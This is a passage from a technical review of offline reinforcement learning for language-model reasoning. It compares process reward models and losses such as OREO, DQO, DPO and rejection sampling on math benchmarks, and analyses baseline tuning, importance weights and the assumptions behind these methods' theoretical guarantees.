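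### Process rewards from outcome marks

Yuan, Li and colleagues, whose identity for summed log-ratios appeared earlier, ran the largest test of using log-ratios to judge reasoning. They used their models as process reward models, which score each step of a solution. To create training data, they had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write eight solutions to each of 33,000 mathematics problems, then graded the final answers. They set β to 0.05.

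The test was best-of-N selection on MATH. Three language models each wrote 4, 16 or 64 solutions per problem, the judge scored every step, and the solution whose worst step scored highest became the answer. Yuan and colleagues also tested the trained judges as solvers of the same kind of problem:

| Model | Average accuracy when selecting | Accuracy when solving |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, no further training | 45.8% | 45.2% |
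| Trained with DPO | 50.4% | 25.8% |
| Trained with NCA | 49.4% | 35.6% |
| Trained with cross-entropy on single marks | 48.4% | 28.6% |
| Trained with KTO | 45.7% | 46.6% |

NCA and KTO are two other losses on log-ratios. Yuan and colleagues also built a judge using Math-Shepherd's method, which labels each step by sampling completions from it. This judge averaged 47.8%, and collecting its data and training it took 38.8 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version. Adding step labels like these to the DPO judge did not help. Yuan and colleagues caution that the labels were noisy and that there might be a better way to use them.

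The three generators solved an average of 39.1% of problems with a single attempt. Choosing by the plain likelihood of an untrained Llama raised that to 45.8%, and DPO training raised it to 50.4%, so more than half of the gain required no marks. Dropping the reference model when scoring reduced accuracy little or not at all, although the score is then no longer the implicit soft value for that reference model.

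The last column is even stranger. At β = 0.05, a policy that satisfied the soft Bellman equation would succeed on nearly every problem that the reference model can sometimes solve. The DPO model solved far fewer problems than the model it started from. Its log-ratios therefore cannot be close to the soft advantages for right and wrong answers, yet they ranked solutions better than those of any other model in the table. This fits the Hamiltonian-cycle result and shows that ranking solutions well does not prove that DPO has recovered the task's Q-function.

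Yuan and colleagues also argue that implicit values should be more accurate than values from sampled completions. They prove that the implicit value lies between the average and the maximum reward over the reference model's continuations. They say that in practice, estimates of the average are too low and the maximum is too high. But a value between an underestimate and an overestimate may not be more accurate than either, and the reward in this proof is the model's own log-ratio, as it is in their identity.

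### Correct steps and promising positions

Best-of-N selection and beam search test how well a judge predicts which solutions will reach the right answer, not how well it identifies correct steps. A model may write a wrong line and then fix it, or write a correct line on a problem it will almost certainly fail. In DQO's failed baseball-card solution, for instance, the estimated value rose when the model derived a contradiction.

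Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, distinguish process reward models, which should assess whether the current step is right, from value models, which should predict future success. They measured both abilities, using *ProcessBench* (2024) for the first. In this benchmark, a judge must find the earliest wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the judge's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on flawless ones, so a judge that flags every solution as flawed scores badly.

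The table sets their own 7-billion-parameter judges beside EurusPRM-Stage1, a judge of the same size built by Yuan and colleagues' implicit method:

| Source of the training signal | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels on steps | 64.9% | 56.5 |
| Another language model's verdict on steps | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Success of sampled completions | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Marks on whole solutions, implicit | 61.6% | 31.2 |

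The first three rows rank in opposite orders on the two tests. The best-of-8 differences are small, and a majority vote over the eight answers scored 66.2%, higher than all four judges. The ProcessBench differences are large, and human labels gave the best results there with less than a third as many examples as either of the next two judges used.

The implicit judge comes last on both tests, perhaps partly because of how Zhang and colleagues turned its scores into decisions. For best-of-8 they multiplied the step scores, though they point out that this makes no sense for estimates of future success, since each estimate already accounts for the steps before it. *SCAN* (2025) instead used the lowest step score, on a different set of benchmarks, and found that EurusPRM-Stage1 trailed a Skywork judge by 1.0 points, compared with the 3.2 that Zhang and colleagues found.

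EurusPRM's main failing on ProcessBench was false alarms. It flagged an error in 58% of the error-free GSM8K solutions, compared with under 5% for the judge trained on human labels. The benchmark needs a cutoff below which a step counts as wrong, and a log-ratio has no natural cutoff because a valid step can slightly lower the chance of success and so get a negative score. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) tests outcome-trained reward models by the change in their score from one step to the next, and tunes the cutoff for each model on the GSM8K part of the benchmark. A better cutoff might also help EurusPRM, whose F1 on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench was already two to three points higher than that of the judge trained on sampled completions.

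Zhang and colleagues also tested the judges on the 521 ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. The implicit judge located the error in 23.5% of them, averaged over the four parts of the benchmark. Four judges trained on sampled completions located it in 3.8% to 13.9%, and the one trained on human labels in 38.2%. A judge can predict success accurately and still miss these errors, since all of these solutions reached the right answer.

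For a soft Bellman loss, future success is the right target, so a low ProcessBench score doesn't by itself disqualify a value. Search is a more relevant test, and predictions of success do well at guiding it. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained several judges from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and used them to guide a smaller Qwen3 model, keeping four partial solutions at a time and sampling eight continuations of each. One judge learned to predict the final mark from every step, which is essentially how OREO's value network begins its training. The smaller model solved 75.2% of a 500-problem MATH test with this judge, compared with 59.8% with a judge trained on human labels of step correctness. The comparison didn't include an implicit value.

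Their own judge estimates two probabilities at each step, that the step breaks a sound solution and that it repairs a broken one, and can learn from both kinds of label:

| Training labels | Beam search accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Step labels | 59.7% | 58.3 |
| Outcome marks | 69.5% | 56.2 |
| Both | 72.2% | 65.8 |

Trained on step labels alone, the judge was slightly better at locating errors but much worse at guiding a search. The amount of data may explain part of this, since the default mix had three outcome-labelled solutions for every step-labelled one. When Gan and colleagues set the repair probability to zero, so that a solution could not recover from a mistake, beam search accuracy fell from 72.2% to 68.9%. A search does better if it sometimes keeps a solution that contains a mistake, because the model may later correct it.

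## Whether step-level consistency yields more accurate models

A value network can guide a search well and still barely improve the policy trained alongside it. The direct test is to train one copy of a model with a per-token soft Bellman loss and another with a loss on whole responses, then count the problems each one solves. Wang and colleagues did this for OREO, and Ji and colleagues did it for DQO. They used models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and benchmarks that were standard in 2024. The scores are useful for comparing methods within one study, but not for judging what current models can do.

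### OREO's results

Wang and colleagues trained two mathematics models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct. They first fine-tuned the Qwen model on the worked solutions in GSM8K and MATH. The DeepSeek model had already been fine-tuned, so they took its starting scores from its developers' paper. For ALFWorld's household tasks, they used MiniCPM, a 2-billion-parameter model, which made five attempts at each training task. They tested it on 134 tasks in unseen environments and 140 in seen ones, with a limit of 40 steps per task.

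The baselines were DPO, KTO (which needs no pairs) and imitation of the correct traces, which most papers call rejection sampling.

| Method | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, MATH | 7B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH | ALFWorld, unseen | ALFWorld, seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 73.5% | 47.5% | 82.9% | 46.8% | 67.2% | 62.9% |
| Rejection sampling | 74.9% | 50.3% | 83.6% | 47.2% | 68.7% | 79.3% |
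| DPO | 74.4% | 49.2% | 82.4% | 47.2% | 69.4% | 64.3% |
| KTO | 73.4% | 48.3% | 82.5% | 46.9% | – | – |
| OREO | 77.3% | 52.5% | 85.9% | 49.2% | 79.1% | 80.7% |

OREO scored highest in every column. In mathematics it led the next-best method by 2.0 to 2.4 points, which means it solved about 30 more problems on GSM8K and 100 to 110 more on MATH. If the two methods had been tested on separate random sets of problems, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.5 points on GSM8K and 1.0 on MATH, so each lead would be one and a half to two standard errors. But both methods were tested on the same problems, which usually makes the standard error smaller, and OREO led in all four mathematics comparisons, so luck in the choice of test problems is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

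The ALFWorld result looks more striking but is less certain. In unseen environments, OREO completed 106 tasks and DPO 93, a gap of 9.7 percentage points with a standard error of about 5. In seen environments, OREO beat rejection sampling by two tasks. DPO also trained on failed attempts but gained almost nothing from them, which weakens Wang and colleagues' claim that OREO's use of failures explains its result in unseen environments. OREO also made three passes over the data, while DPO and rejection sampling made one.

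Wang and colleagues also repeated the process three times with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, collecting new traces from the updated policy each time. OREO's accuracy kept rising through the third round, while rejection sampling's was levelling off. They suggest that each new policy makes new kinds of mistakes, which OREO can learn from and rejection sampling cannot. This explanation is reasonable, but it supports using wrong traces at all, which a whole-response loss can also do.

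### How well tuned the baselines were

In the mathematics experiments, the learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁶ for OREO and rejection sampling, 5 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO, and 5 × 10⁻⁸ for KTO on the smaller model. The penalty strength β was 0.03 for OREO and 0.1 for DPO.

A later study shows how much a learning rate can matter. Oh, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on eight stored solutions to each of 12,000 MATH problems, leaving out problems whose solutions were all right or all wrong. They ran DPO at four learning rates and averaged accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks:

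| DPO learning rate | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 38.8% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.9% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 39.2% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 47.9% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 34.6% |

The learning rate that Wang and colleagues chose for DPO barely changed accuracy here, while the one they chose for OREO raised it by nine points. Changing β had less effect, with accuracy staying between 44.8% and 47.9% for values from 0.05 to 0.3.

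The DPO baseline in the OREO experiments may have been undertrained. Wang and colleagues list only one learning rate for DPO on all their models, although the best rate varies a lot between models, and DPO barely changed the scores of the two mathematics models. This evidence is not conclusive, because DPO can work even at a very low rate. Ji and colleagues used only 5 × 10⁻⁸ for DPO on Gemma, and it still raised GSM8K accuracy by 24 points. But since DPO may have barely changed the mathematics models, the gap of about three points between OREO and DPO is weak evidence about credit assignment.

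The number of pairs is probably a smaller problem. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, DPO used up to six pairs per problem, or twelve responses, while OREO used ten traces. For the larger model, DPO used up to ten pairs, or twenty responses, while OREO trained twice on at most eight traces. The two methods therefore processed similar amounts of text on problems with both right and wrong solutions.

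Random variation between training runs is harder to rule out. Wang and colleagues report one score per method, without repeated runs. Ji and colleagues give error ranges, but these come from sampling answers five times from one trained model, so they don't include this variation. Oh and colleagues repeated DPO with three random seeds and got 66.6%, 68.9% and 69.4% on a 500-problem subset of MATH, and between 83.2% and 85.1% on GSM8K. They used a different model, and the small size of the MATH subset exaggerates the spread. Even so, changing only the seed moved scores by about as much as OREO's lead over rejection sampling.

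### DQO's results

Ji and colleagues sampled 20 solutions to each training problem and compared methods on two general-purpose models, Gemma and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, and a third model, Qwen2.5-QwQ. They made Qwen2.5-QwQ by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 4,096 solutions written by QwQ-32B-Preview, a model that reasons at length. They then trained Qwen2.5-QwQ on 8,919 olympiad-level problems. The GSM8K and MATH scores below are for greedy decoding, and the AIME scores are averages over 30 sampled answers per problem.

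| Method | Gemma, GSM8K | Gemma, MATH | Qwen2, GSM8K | Qwen2, MATH | QwQ, GSM8K | QwQ, MATH | QwQ, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 17.0% | 76.2% | 53.7% | 76.6% | 58.6% | 14.3% |
| Rejection sampling | 53.6% | 21.7% | 84.2% | 57.5% | 82.0% | 71.4% | 23.1% |
| DPO | 63.5% | 23.2% | 85.4% | 58.7% | 82.0% | 68.2% | 17.4% |
| DRO | 62.9% | 24.6% | 86.7% | 58.5% | 79.9% | 66.9% | 17.0% |
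| DQO | 64.5% | 24.9% | 88.0% | 59.1% | 83.0% | 74.2% | 25.3% |

DQO again has the best score in every column. When the models sampled their answers, DPO beat it once, by half a point on GSM8K with Qwen2. Most of DQO's leads are small, though, and Ji and colleagues tuned it more thoroughly than DPO or KTO. They chose DPO's settings from two values of β and three learning rates, and reused them for KTO. For DQO they chose from five values of β, three policy learning rates and two value learning rates, up to 30 combinations, and picked the best checkpoint from up to five passes over the data.

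### Why rejection sampling is hard to beat

Although it ignores every wrong trace, rejection sampling beat DPO in three of the four mathematics columns of OREO's results and tied with it in the fourth. It also came second to DQO on two of the three Qwen2.5-QwQ benchmarks and tied for second on the other.

This is partly because, at small β, it has almost the same target policy as the soft Bellman losses. If the dataset contains many correct traces, a more elaborate loss adds little.

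Rejection sampling is also easy to train. Its updates only raise the probability of successful solutions, so it can't make correct solutions less likely while suppressing wrong ones, as DPO sometimes does. It therefore tolerates large steps. Ji and colleagues used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for rejection sampling on Qwen2.5-QwQ, 40 times the rate they used for DQO.

Rejection sampling is weaker when correct traces are scarce. Only 31% of Gemma's stored GSM8K solutions and 19% of its MATH solutions were correct. On GSM8K, rejection sampling raised Gemma's accuracy from 39.7% to 53.6%. DPO and DRO, which also learn from wrong traces but have no token-level value, beat rejection sampling by more than nine points, and DQO added about one more. KTO also learns from wrong traces but reached only 50.5%. These results suggest that learning from failures can help a weak model a lot, though not with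 every loss, and that most of the benefit doesn't depend on knowing which token failed.

### Changing only the size of the action

The most direct comparisons for credit assignment keep the method the same and change what counts as one action. Wang and colleagues trained OREO at the level of tokens, steps and whole responses. Their chart of the scores shows that the response-level version did worse than the token-level one, chiefly on GSM8K. The step-level version performed about as well as the token-level one, and slightly better on GSM8K. They suggest that the value network is not accurate enough at individual tokens, so finer credit adds noise.

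This supports the idea that some credit below the level of the response is useful. But the versions also differ in how strongly they hold the policy to the reference model. The weight α on the added KL term was 0.01 in the token-level version and 0.3 in the response-level version, but the larger weight gives the weaker penalty, because the response-level loss contains one squared residual for the whole response while the KL term is still an average over its T tokens. For small departures from the reference model, the residual and the KL term together act like a penalty of strength β + α/(2βT). For a 300-token response, that is 0.03 + 0.3/18, or about 0.047, compared with 0.197 for the token-level version. The response-level policy was therefore freer to move away from the reference model, which may have helped or hurt it.

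DQO and DRO make a cleaner pair. DRO is DQO with the whole response as a single action, and Ji and colleagues searched the same settings for both and ended up with the same β and the same policy learning rates. DQO's lead in percentage points was:

| Model | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, sampled | MATH, greedy | MATH, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
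| Qwen2.5-QwQ | 3.1 | 9.4 | 7.3 | 11.9 |

With greedy decoding on Gemma, DQO answered 21 more GSM8K problems and 17 more MATH problems correctly. Both leads are within one standard error. On Qwen2, DQO's leads are about as small with greedy decoding but larger with sampling.

The Qwen2.5-QwQ gaps are far too large to be sampling error, and they are the best evidence for token-level values in either paper. The model writes much longer solutions than Gemma, and a single score for the whole response should be least informative when solutions are long.

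Rejection sampling assigns no credit within a trace, yet it beat DRO on the same model by 8.5 points on sampled GSM8K and 10.7 on sampled MATH, which is most of DQO's lead over DRO. Before training, switching from greedy decoding to sampling lowered this model's accuracy by 7 points on GSM8K and 10 on MATH. The drops were 7 and 12 points after DRO, 1 and 5 after rejection sampling, and 1 and 7 after DQO. Much of the benefit of rejection sampling and DQO was therefore that they made the model's sampled answers more reliable. DRO failed to do this, and the reason need not involve credit assignment. On Qwen2.5-QwQ, DQO led rejection sampling by 2.8 points on greedy MATH, 1 on greedy GSM8K and 2.2 on AIME, where the difference is less than one problem.

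DQO also uses importance weights, which the published version of DRO lacks. Without these weights in its policy loss, DQO scored below DRO.

### When OREO's authors ran DQO

Wang and colleagues trained DQO themselves, using the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and traces as for OREO. DQO reached 75.1% on GSM8K and 49.4% on MATH, compared with 77.3% and 52.5% for OREO and 74.4% and 49.2% for DPO.

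DQO learns a value at every token, as OREO does. It scored 0.7 points above DPO on GSM8K and 0.2 above it on MATH, where it fell behind rejection sampling. If token-level values were the main source of OREO's lead, DQO should have kept most of that lead. So either the reproduction was poor or something else in OREO accounts for most of the gain.

It is quite possible that Wang and colleagues reproduced DQO poorly. Ji and colleagues had not released their code, and Wang and colleagues list no learning rate for DQO. If they used the rates Ji and colleagues published, DQO's learning rate was at most a tenth of OREO's. In the original experiments, DQO beat DPO on MATH by 6 points with Qwen2.5-QwQ but by less than 2 with the other two models, so the small gap in the reproduction is not unusual.

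OREO's extra KL term is the most obvious other explanation for its gains. Oh and colleagues tested a KL penalty on Off-RL, a baseline with no learned value that raises the average per-token probability (a geometric mean) of correct traces and lowers that of wrong ones. The penalty raised Off-RL's average over the seven benchmarks from 46.3% to 48.4% and its score on the MATH subset from 66.7% to 71.7%, though its GSM8K score fell by ten points. Two weaker penalties made almost no difference to the average. The penalty measures divergence in the opposite direction from OREO's, so the numbers don't transfer, but a regulariser alone can evidently add several points on MATH.

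The stop-gradient is a less likely cause because DQO's published loss blocks the same gradients at its best setting, although the reproduction may have handled them differently. A run of OREO with α set to 0 would resolve much of this uncertainty, but Wang and colleagues do not report one.

### Later comparisons on fixed traces

Nobody appears to have published an independent rerun of OREO or DQO on fixed traces. Two surveys cover OREO, but neither tests it. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) repeats the original claims, and *LLM Post-Training* (2025) adds that the compute OREO needs grows with the length of the traces and the training of the value model. The GN-IVO paper did run OREO, but on fresh samples.

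Oh and colleagues cite OREO without running it, but their experiments help show how far a whole-response method can get. Their method, Future Policy Approximation, changes only the weight that Off-RL puts on each trace. Right and wrong solutions share many tokens, so making a wrong solution less likely also makes text that correct solutions need less likely. Off-RL reduces the weight of a wrong trace only after its probability has fallen, which may be too late to protect the shared tokens. Future Policy Approximation extrapolates the model's movement away from the reference model to predict where training is heading, and sets the weight from the predicted probability. Over three training runs it averaged 50.9%, compared with 47.0% for DPO and 46.7% for Off-RL.

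The method still gives every token in a trace the same weight and uses no value network. Yet its 3.9-point gain over a well-tuned DPO baseline was larger than OREO's gain over a possibly undertrained one on any of the four mathematics tests. OREO's lead, too, may come less from finding the bad token than from keeping wrong traces from doing harm. Comparing both methods on the same data could test this, but no one seems to have done so.

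Oh and colleagues also tested an offline version of A\*-PO, which fits the whole-response soft Bellman equation using a prompt value estimated from samples. It averaged 44.8% on Qwen3-4B-Base, three points below DPO, and 46.0% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 45.6% for DPO. This is only weak evidence against whole-response soft Bellman losses, because this version used a β of 0.5 to estimate the prompt's value and 0.001 to train the policy, so its loss doesn't match the equation for any single β.

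Marking the step where a solution goes wrong did not obviously help either. DPO averaged 44.2% when trained on about 10,000 published pairs of right and wrong steps, compared with 47.9% when trained on pairs of the model's own complete solutions. Oh and colleagues point out that other models wrote the step data, which may explain the shortfall.

Step-level methods do look better when the values come from sampled completions. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) trains a policy to match values estimated by tree search at each step. With this method, Llama-3-8B reached 80.6% on GSM8K, compared with 76.6% for Step-DPO, and Llama-3-70B reached 90.7%, compared with 87.7%. Replacing the search estimates with a trained value network made the results worse. This fits the suspicion that credit assignment can be useful, but that a value network trained on one mark per trace does it poorly. However, the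 tree search requires sampling new completions, which training from a fixed store of traces rules out.

The gains may also shrink as models improve. Liu and colleagues ran their step-level method, which trains its critic on sampled completions, for two rounds on several models. A Llama model that began at 41.9% on MATH gained 8.6 points, while one that began at 74.5% gained 1.9 points on MATH and lost 0.1 on GSM8K.

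### Long traces, code and tools

Recent offline work on very long solutions has mostly applied the loss to whole responses. *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (2026) (the name is unrelated to Path Consistency Learning) trains this way on traces of more than 32,000 tokens, without importance weights. It recommends offline training mainly for refining models that are already strong. *Exploring the Potential of Offline RL for Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that LD-DPO, a simple variant of DPO, improves reasoning models about as much as complex online methods do. These results show that models can learn from long traces without token-level values, but not that token-level values would fail on such traces.

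Results on code generation are similar. Oh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on stored programs labeled by whether they worked. Its average score over three benchmarks rose from 32.0% to 40.3% with DPO, 40.8% with Off-RL and 41.6% with their own method. They did not test a learned token-level value on code generation.

A token-level loss has its clearest advantage in tool use, because of how the reward is distributed. Clavier and colleagues compared ShiQ, their token-level loss without a value network, with DPO, DRO and Contrastive Policy Gradient (CoPG), an off-policy method that works on whole responses. They first tested the methods on a five-by-five grid, where an agent walks from a fixed start to the far corner. Every method learned to reach the corner when it held the only reward, but only ShiQ consistently collected both parts of the reward when they moved one part to a square on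 the way.

Results with language models were similar. On single-turn conversation data, with one score per response, ShiQ and CoPG reached similar rewards, and DPO and DRO reached lower ones. ShiQ did best on BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which a model calls functions over several turns and earns a reward at each turn. ShiQ could use the position of each reward to identify which turns had gone well, while CoPG lost that information by adding the rewards together. A dataset of worked solutions scored only at the end resembles the first grid and the single-turn data, where the token-level loss did no better than the best whole-response method.

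## What a fixed set of traces can and cannot teach

Only the optimal policy and value satisfy the soft Bellman equation on every trace, regardless of the trace's source. A policy in training violates the equation on some traces, and the stored traces determine which violations the loss reduces.

If the reference model solves a prompt half the time and β = 1, the prompt's soft value is 0.620 and the optimal policy succeeds 73.1% of the time. If the value estimate is stuck at 0.5, perhaps because the value network doesn't separate this prompt from harder ones, the target log-ratio is 0.5 for a right answer and −0.5 for a wrong one. No policy can meet both targets, because the probabilities would add up to 1.13. Minimising the squared residual then gives a success rate of 71.4% if half the stored traces are right, 76.0% if nine in ten are right and 69.9% if one in ten is. With the correct value,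 the success rate would be 73.1% in all three cases.

### Importance weights

In DQO, Ji and colleagues weight each trace by π/π_ref, capped at e, because the value loss averages over the stored traces rather than traces generated by the current policy. In the two-step example at β = 1, if the policy has raised the probability of a correct finish after the good opening from 0.80 to 0.85, the average of R − β Σ ℓ is 0.809 over the reference model's traces and 0.842 over the policy's own. Both averages equal 0.865 once the policy is optimal, because R − β Σ ℓ is then the same on every continuation.

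Gemma's greedy accuracy on GSM8K was 64.5% with weights on both losses and 63.5% without weights on the value loss. Two runs without weights on the policy loss reached only 58.7% and 56.0%.

Both of those scores are below the 62.9% that Ji and colleagues report for DRO, which treats the whole response as one action. DRO as published has no importance weights, which Richemond and colleagues avoid partly because of their high variance. Ji and colleagues don't say whether they added weights to their DRO baseline. If they ran it as published, the unweighted token-level method scored 4 to 7 points below the unweighted whole-response method, and DQO's lead of 1.6 points depended on the weights. If they did weight DRO, the ablation provides little evidence about how the size of the action affects performance.

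The weights may help for a reason other than the one Ji and colleagues give. Their argument is about the value loss, but removing the weights there lowered the score by one point on GSM8K and 2.6 on MATH, while removing them from the policy loss lowered it by six to eight points. In the policy loss, the weights also limit the influence of wrong traces, which make up most of Gemma's stored GSM8K traces.

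### What TBRM's guarantee assumes

Yuan and colleagues prove that TBRM can approach the optimal policy using traces from any source. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound on the trained policy's shortfall in the KL-penalised objective is

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ √( H C ( β²ε + H²d/n ) )

Here π̂ is the trained policy, H is the number of tokens in a trace, n is the number of traces and d is the number of parameters. Training stopped within ε of the lowest possible loss, and C measures coverage. The theorem assumes that the traces are independent samples from one policy and that the logits are bounded and change smoothly with the parameters. It also assumes realisability, meaning that some setting of the parameters makes the logits equal the optimal Q-function.

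Coverage compares the partial traces a policy would write with those in the data, one token position at a time. For a single policy, it is the probability that the policy writes a partial trace divided by the probability that the source of the data writes it, averaged over the partial traces the policy writes. A partial trace includes every token up to its position, so at the last token the ratio compares the probabilities of whole traces.

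By this measure, traces from the reference model cover the optimal policy well. If the reference model solves a problem half the time, the optimal policy at small β roughly doubles the probability of each correct trace, so the measure is about 2. For a problem it solves 1% of the time, the measure is about 100. But C is the largest value of this measure over all policies the network can express, including one that always writes the same 300-token solution. If the reference model gave those tokens a typical probability of 0.8, the measure for that policy is about 10²⁹.

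The proof needs coverage for only two policies, the optimal one and the trained one. Yuan and colleagues first show that the shortfall is at most twice the larger of the two policies' average absolute residuals, each measured on that policy's own traces. Nobody knows in advance what the trained policy will write, so the theorem has to allow for the worst case.

Even with perfect coverage, the bound is too loose to predict anything about a real network. For 150,000 traces of 300 tokens each and a model with 1.5 billion parameters, H²d/n is 900 million, yet the untrained reference model is at most 1 below the optimum. The theorem is useful for showing how errors grow with trace length and shrink with more traces.

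Without realisability, the policy with the lowest loss is a compromise that depends on the mix of traces, as in the example with the stuck value. Without coverage, the loss can reach zero while the policy gets worse. Suppose the reference model answers a prompt correctly half the time and splits the rest evenly between two mistakes, and the store contains only one of the two. Let β be 0.03 and let the learned value of the prompt be 1.03, which is 0.05 too high. The following policy has zero residual on every stored trace:

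| Answer | In the store | Reference model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Yes | 50% | 18% |
| First mistake | Yes | 25% | about 0% |
| Second mistake | No | 25% | 82% |

A developer could rule out this policy, but not every policy like it, by capping the value at 1, the largest reward available. With a value of exactly 1, the equation still holds on the stored traces if the probability of the right answer stays at 50% and that of the missing mistake doubles to 50%. Ten stored solutions to a hard problem always leave out most of the possible mistakes, so only the network's ability to generalise from those solutions prevents a missing mistake from becoming this likely.

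### How far each loss pushes a wrong trace

The squared loss sets a finite target for the sum of each trace's log-ratios. At β = 0.03, on a problem the reference model solves half the time, the target is 0.69 for a right trace and −32.6 for a wrong one, in natural-log units (nats). The target for a wrong trace makes it about 150 trillion times less likely than under the reference model. As β shrinks, the target for a right trace stays close to 0.69, while the target for a wrong one falls roughly as −1/β.

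This imbalance also affects the first update. If the prompt's value starts at the correct 0.979, a right trace has a residual of 0.021 and a wrong one has −0.979, so each wrong trace gets 47 times the push of a right one. If the value starts at the plain success rate of 0.5, the two pushes are equal in size. Over unlimited samples from the reference model, both starting values give the same average first update, but over ten stored traces the updates can differ a great deal.

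When the grader always prefers right answers, DPO has no finite target because of the shape of its loss, not because it uses pairs. Richemond and colleagues list the losses of several pairwise methods as functions of z, which is β times the gap between the two responses' log-ratios. DPO uses log(1 + e^(−z)), which keeps falling as z grows. IPO uses (z − 1)², which is lowest at a gap of 1/β, and SLiC uses max(0, 1 − z), which is zero once the gap reaches 1/β.

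In practice, a finite target 33 nats away offers little protection. At β = 0.1, DPO's push falls to half its initial size at a gap of 11 nats and to 7% at 33. At β = 0.03, the squared loss still pushes a wrong trace down half as hard as at the start after the trace has fallen 16 nats. Any harm to other text is likely to happen well before either push becomes negligible.

### Where the removed probability goes

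Probabilities must sum to 1, so lowering the probability of a wrong trace raises the probability of other text. Suppose a model gives three continuations probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and an update lowers the third. The gradient raises the scores of the other two in proportion to their current probabilities, so the first score rises more. After a step of size 1, the probabilities are 0.71, 0.26 and 0.03. The second continuation has become less likely even though the data contained no evidence against it. If the second was correct and the first was wrong, the model now fails more often.

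This doesn't change the squared loss if neither of the other continuations is in the store. Expanding the square gives a penalty on squared log-ratios. Richemond and colleagues note that its gradient matches that of the KL penalty only when the current policy generated the traces. On older traces, the squared penalty limits changes only in the probability of the stored text. OREO's extra KL term, by contrast, restrains any token that gains probability at a stored position, which may be how it helps.

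Lowering the probability of a wrong solution can also lower the probability of right ones that share its text, and Oh and colleagues measured this effect on MATH. The updates from right and wrong solutions opposed each other far more strongly than the updates from preferred and rejected texts did in datasets of film reviews and assistant replies. The wrong solutions also had consistently larger gradients. When they trained with their baseline, Off-RL, both right and wrong traces became less probable.

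Off-RL gives a wrong trace less weight as the trace becomes less likely, but the weight falls slowly because it is the geometric mean of the trace's token probabilities. If a 300-token trace loses 30 nats of log-probability, its weight falls by less than 10%. The trace has to lose more than 400 nats for its weight to fall from 0.8 to 0.2. In a long run, accuracy collapsed at about 14,000 steps, and the weights on many wrong traces didn't fall below 0.2 until then.

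### Weighting by the predicted policy

Future Policy Approximation takes the weight from a predicted later policy instead:

π̂ ∝ π_ref × (π/π_ref)^(1+λ)

where π̂ now stands for the predicted policy. With λ = 2, the prediction triples each token's log-ratio and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If a token has only one alternative and training has lowered its probability from 0.8 to 0.7, the predicted probability is 0.44. The weight on a wrong trace made of such tokens drops to 0.44, while Off-RL would still use 0.7.

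Oh and colleagues found that extrapolating from an earlier Off-RL model closely predicted a later one. The KL divergence between the model at 5,000 steps and the same run at 20,000 steps was 12.69. Extrapolating the earlier model with λ = 2 reduced it to 0.67. Training with the new weights kept the probabilities of correct traces nearly level, and accuracy did not collapse.

They also tested parts of the method separately on Qwen3-4B-Base, averaging over their seven mathematics benchmarks:

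| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Off-RL | 46.3% |
| Off-RL, learning rate decaying faster | 42.7% |
| Off-RL, half the penalty on wrong traces | 45.1% |
| Predicted weights on wrong traces only | 47.9% |
| Predicted weights on right traces only | 18.6% |
| Predicted weights on both | 51.8% |

Smaller steps and a milder penalty both made Off-RL worse, so the gain doesn't come simply from training more gently. Restraint on wrong traces alone gives only 1.6 of the 5.5 points, although Oh and colleagues attribute most of the gain to it. Reweighting right traces without that restraint severely hurts performance. The probabilities of right traces are falling, so the prediction lowers their weights, which makes the probabilities fall faster. The rest of the gain apparently needs both parts.

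Off-RL is not a soft Bellman loss, so these results apply to soft Bellman losses only by analogy. At first, the squared loss does even less to reduce the push against a wrong trace as that trace becomes less likely. At β = 0.03, after a wrong trace's log-probability has fallen by 5 nats, 85% of the push remains, whereas DQO's importance weight would cut it to under 1%.

### Why losses without importance weights are more cautious than they look

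Some recent methods use a squared loss without importance weights and still train stably on old traces. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called OAPL. A copy of the model generates groups of solutions and also serves as the reference model. OAPL uses DRO's loss and estimates each prompt's soft value from the rewards in its group. It periodically replaces the copy with the trained policy and discards the old traces.

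Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think*, work out which policy this kind of loss produces when its estimate V̂ of the prompt's value is wrong. Let A = R − V̂, and let ρ be the policy's probability of a trace divided by the old copy's. Meeting every target would require ρ = e^(A/β), and the probabilities would then add up to

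Z = E_old[ e^(A/β) ]

With the true soft value, Z is 1 and the policy can meet every target. Otherwise it has to compromise, and the best compromise satisfies

log ρ + τρ = A/β

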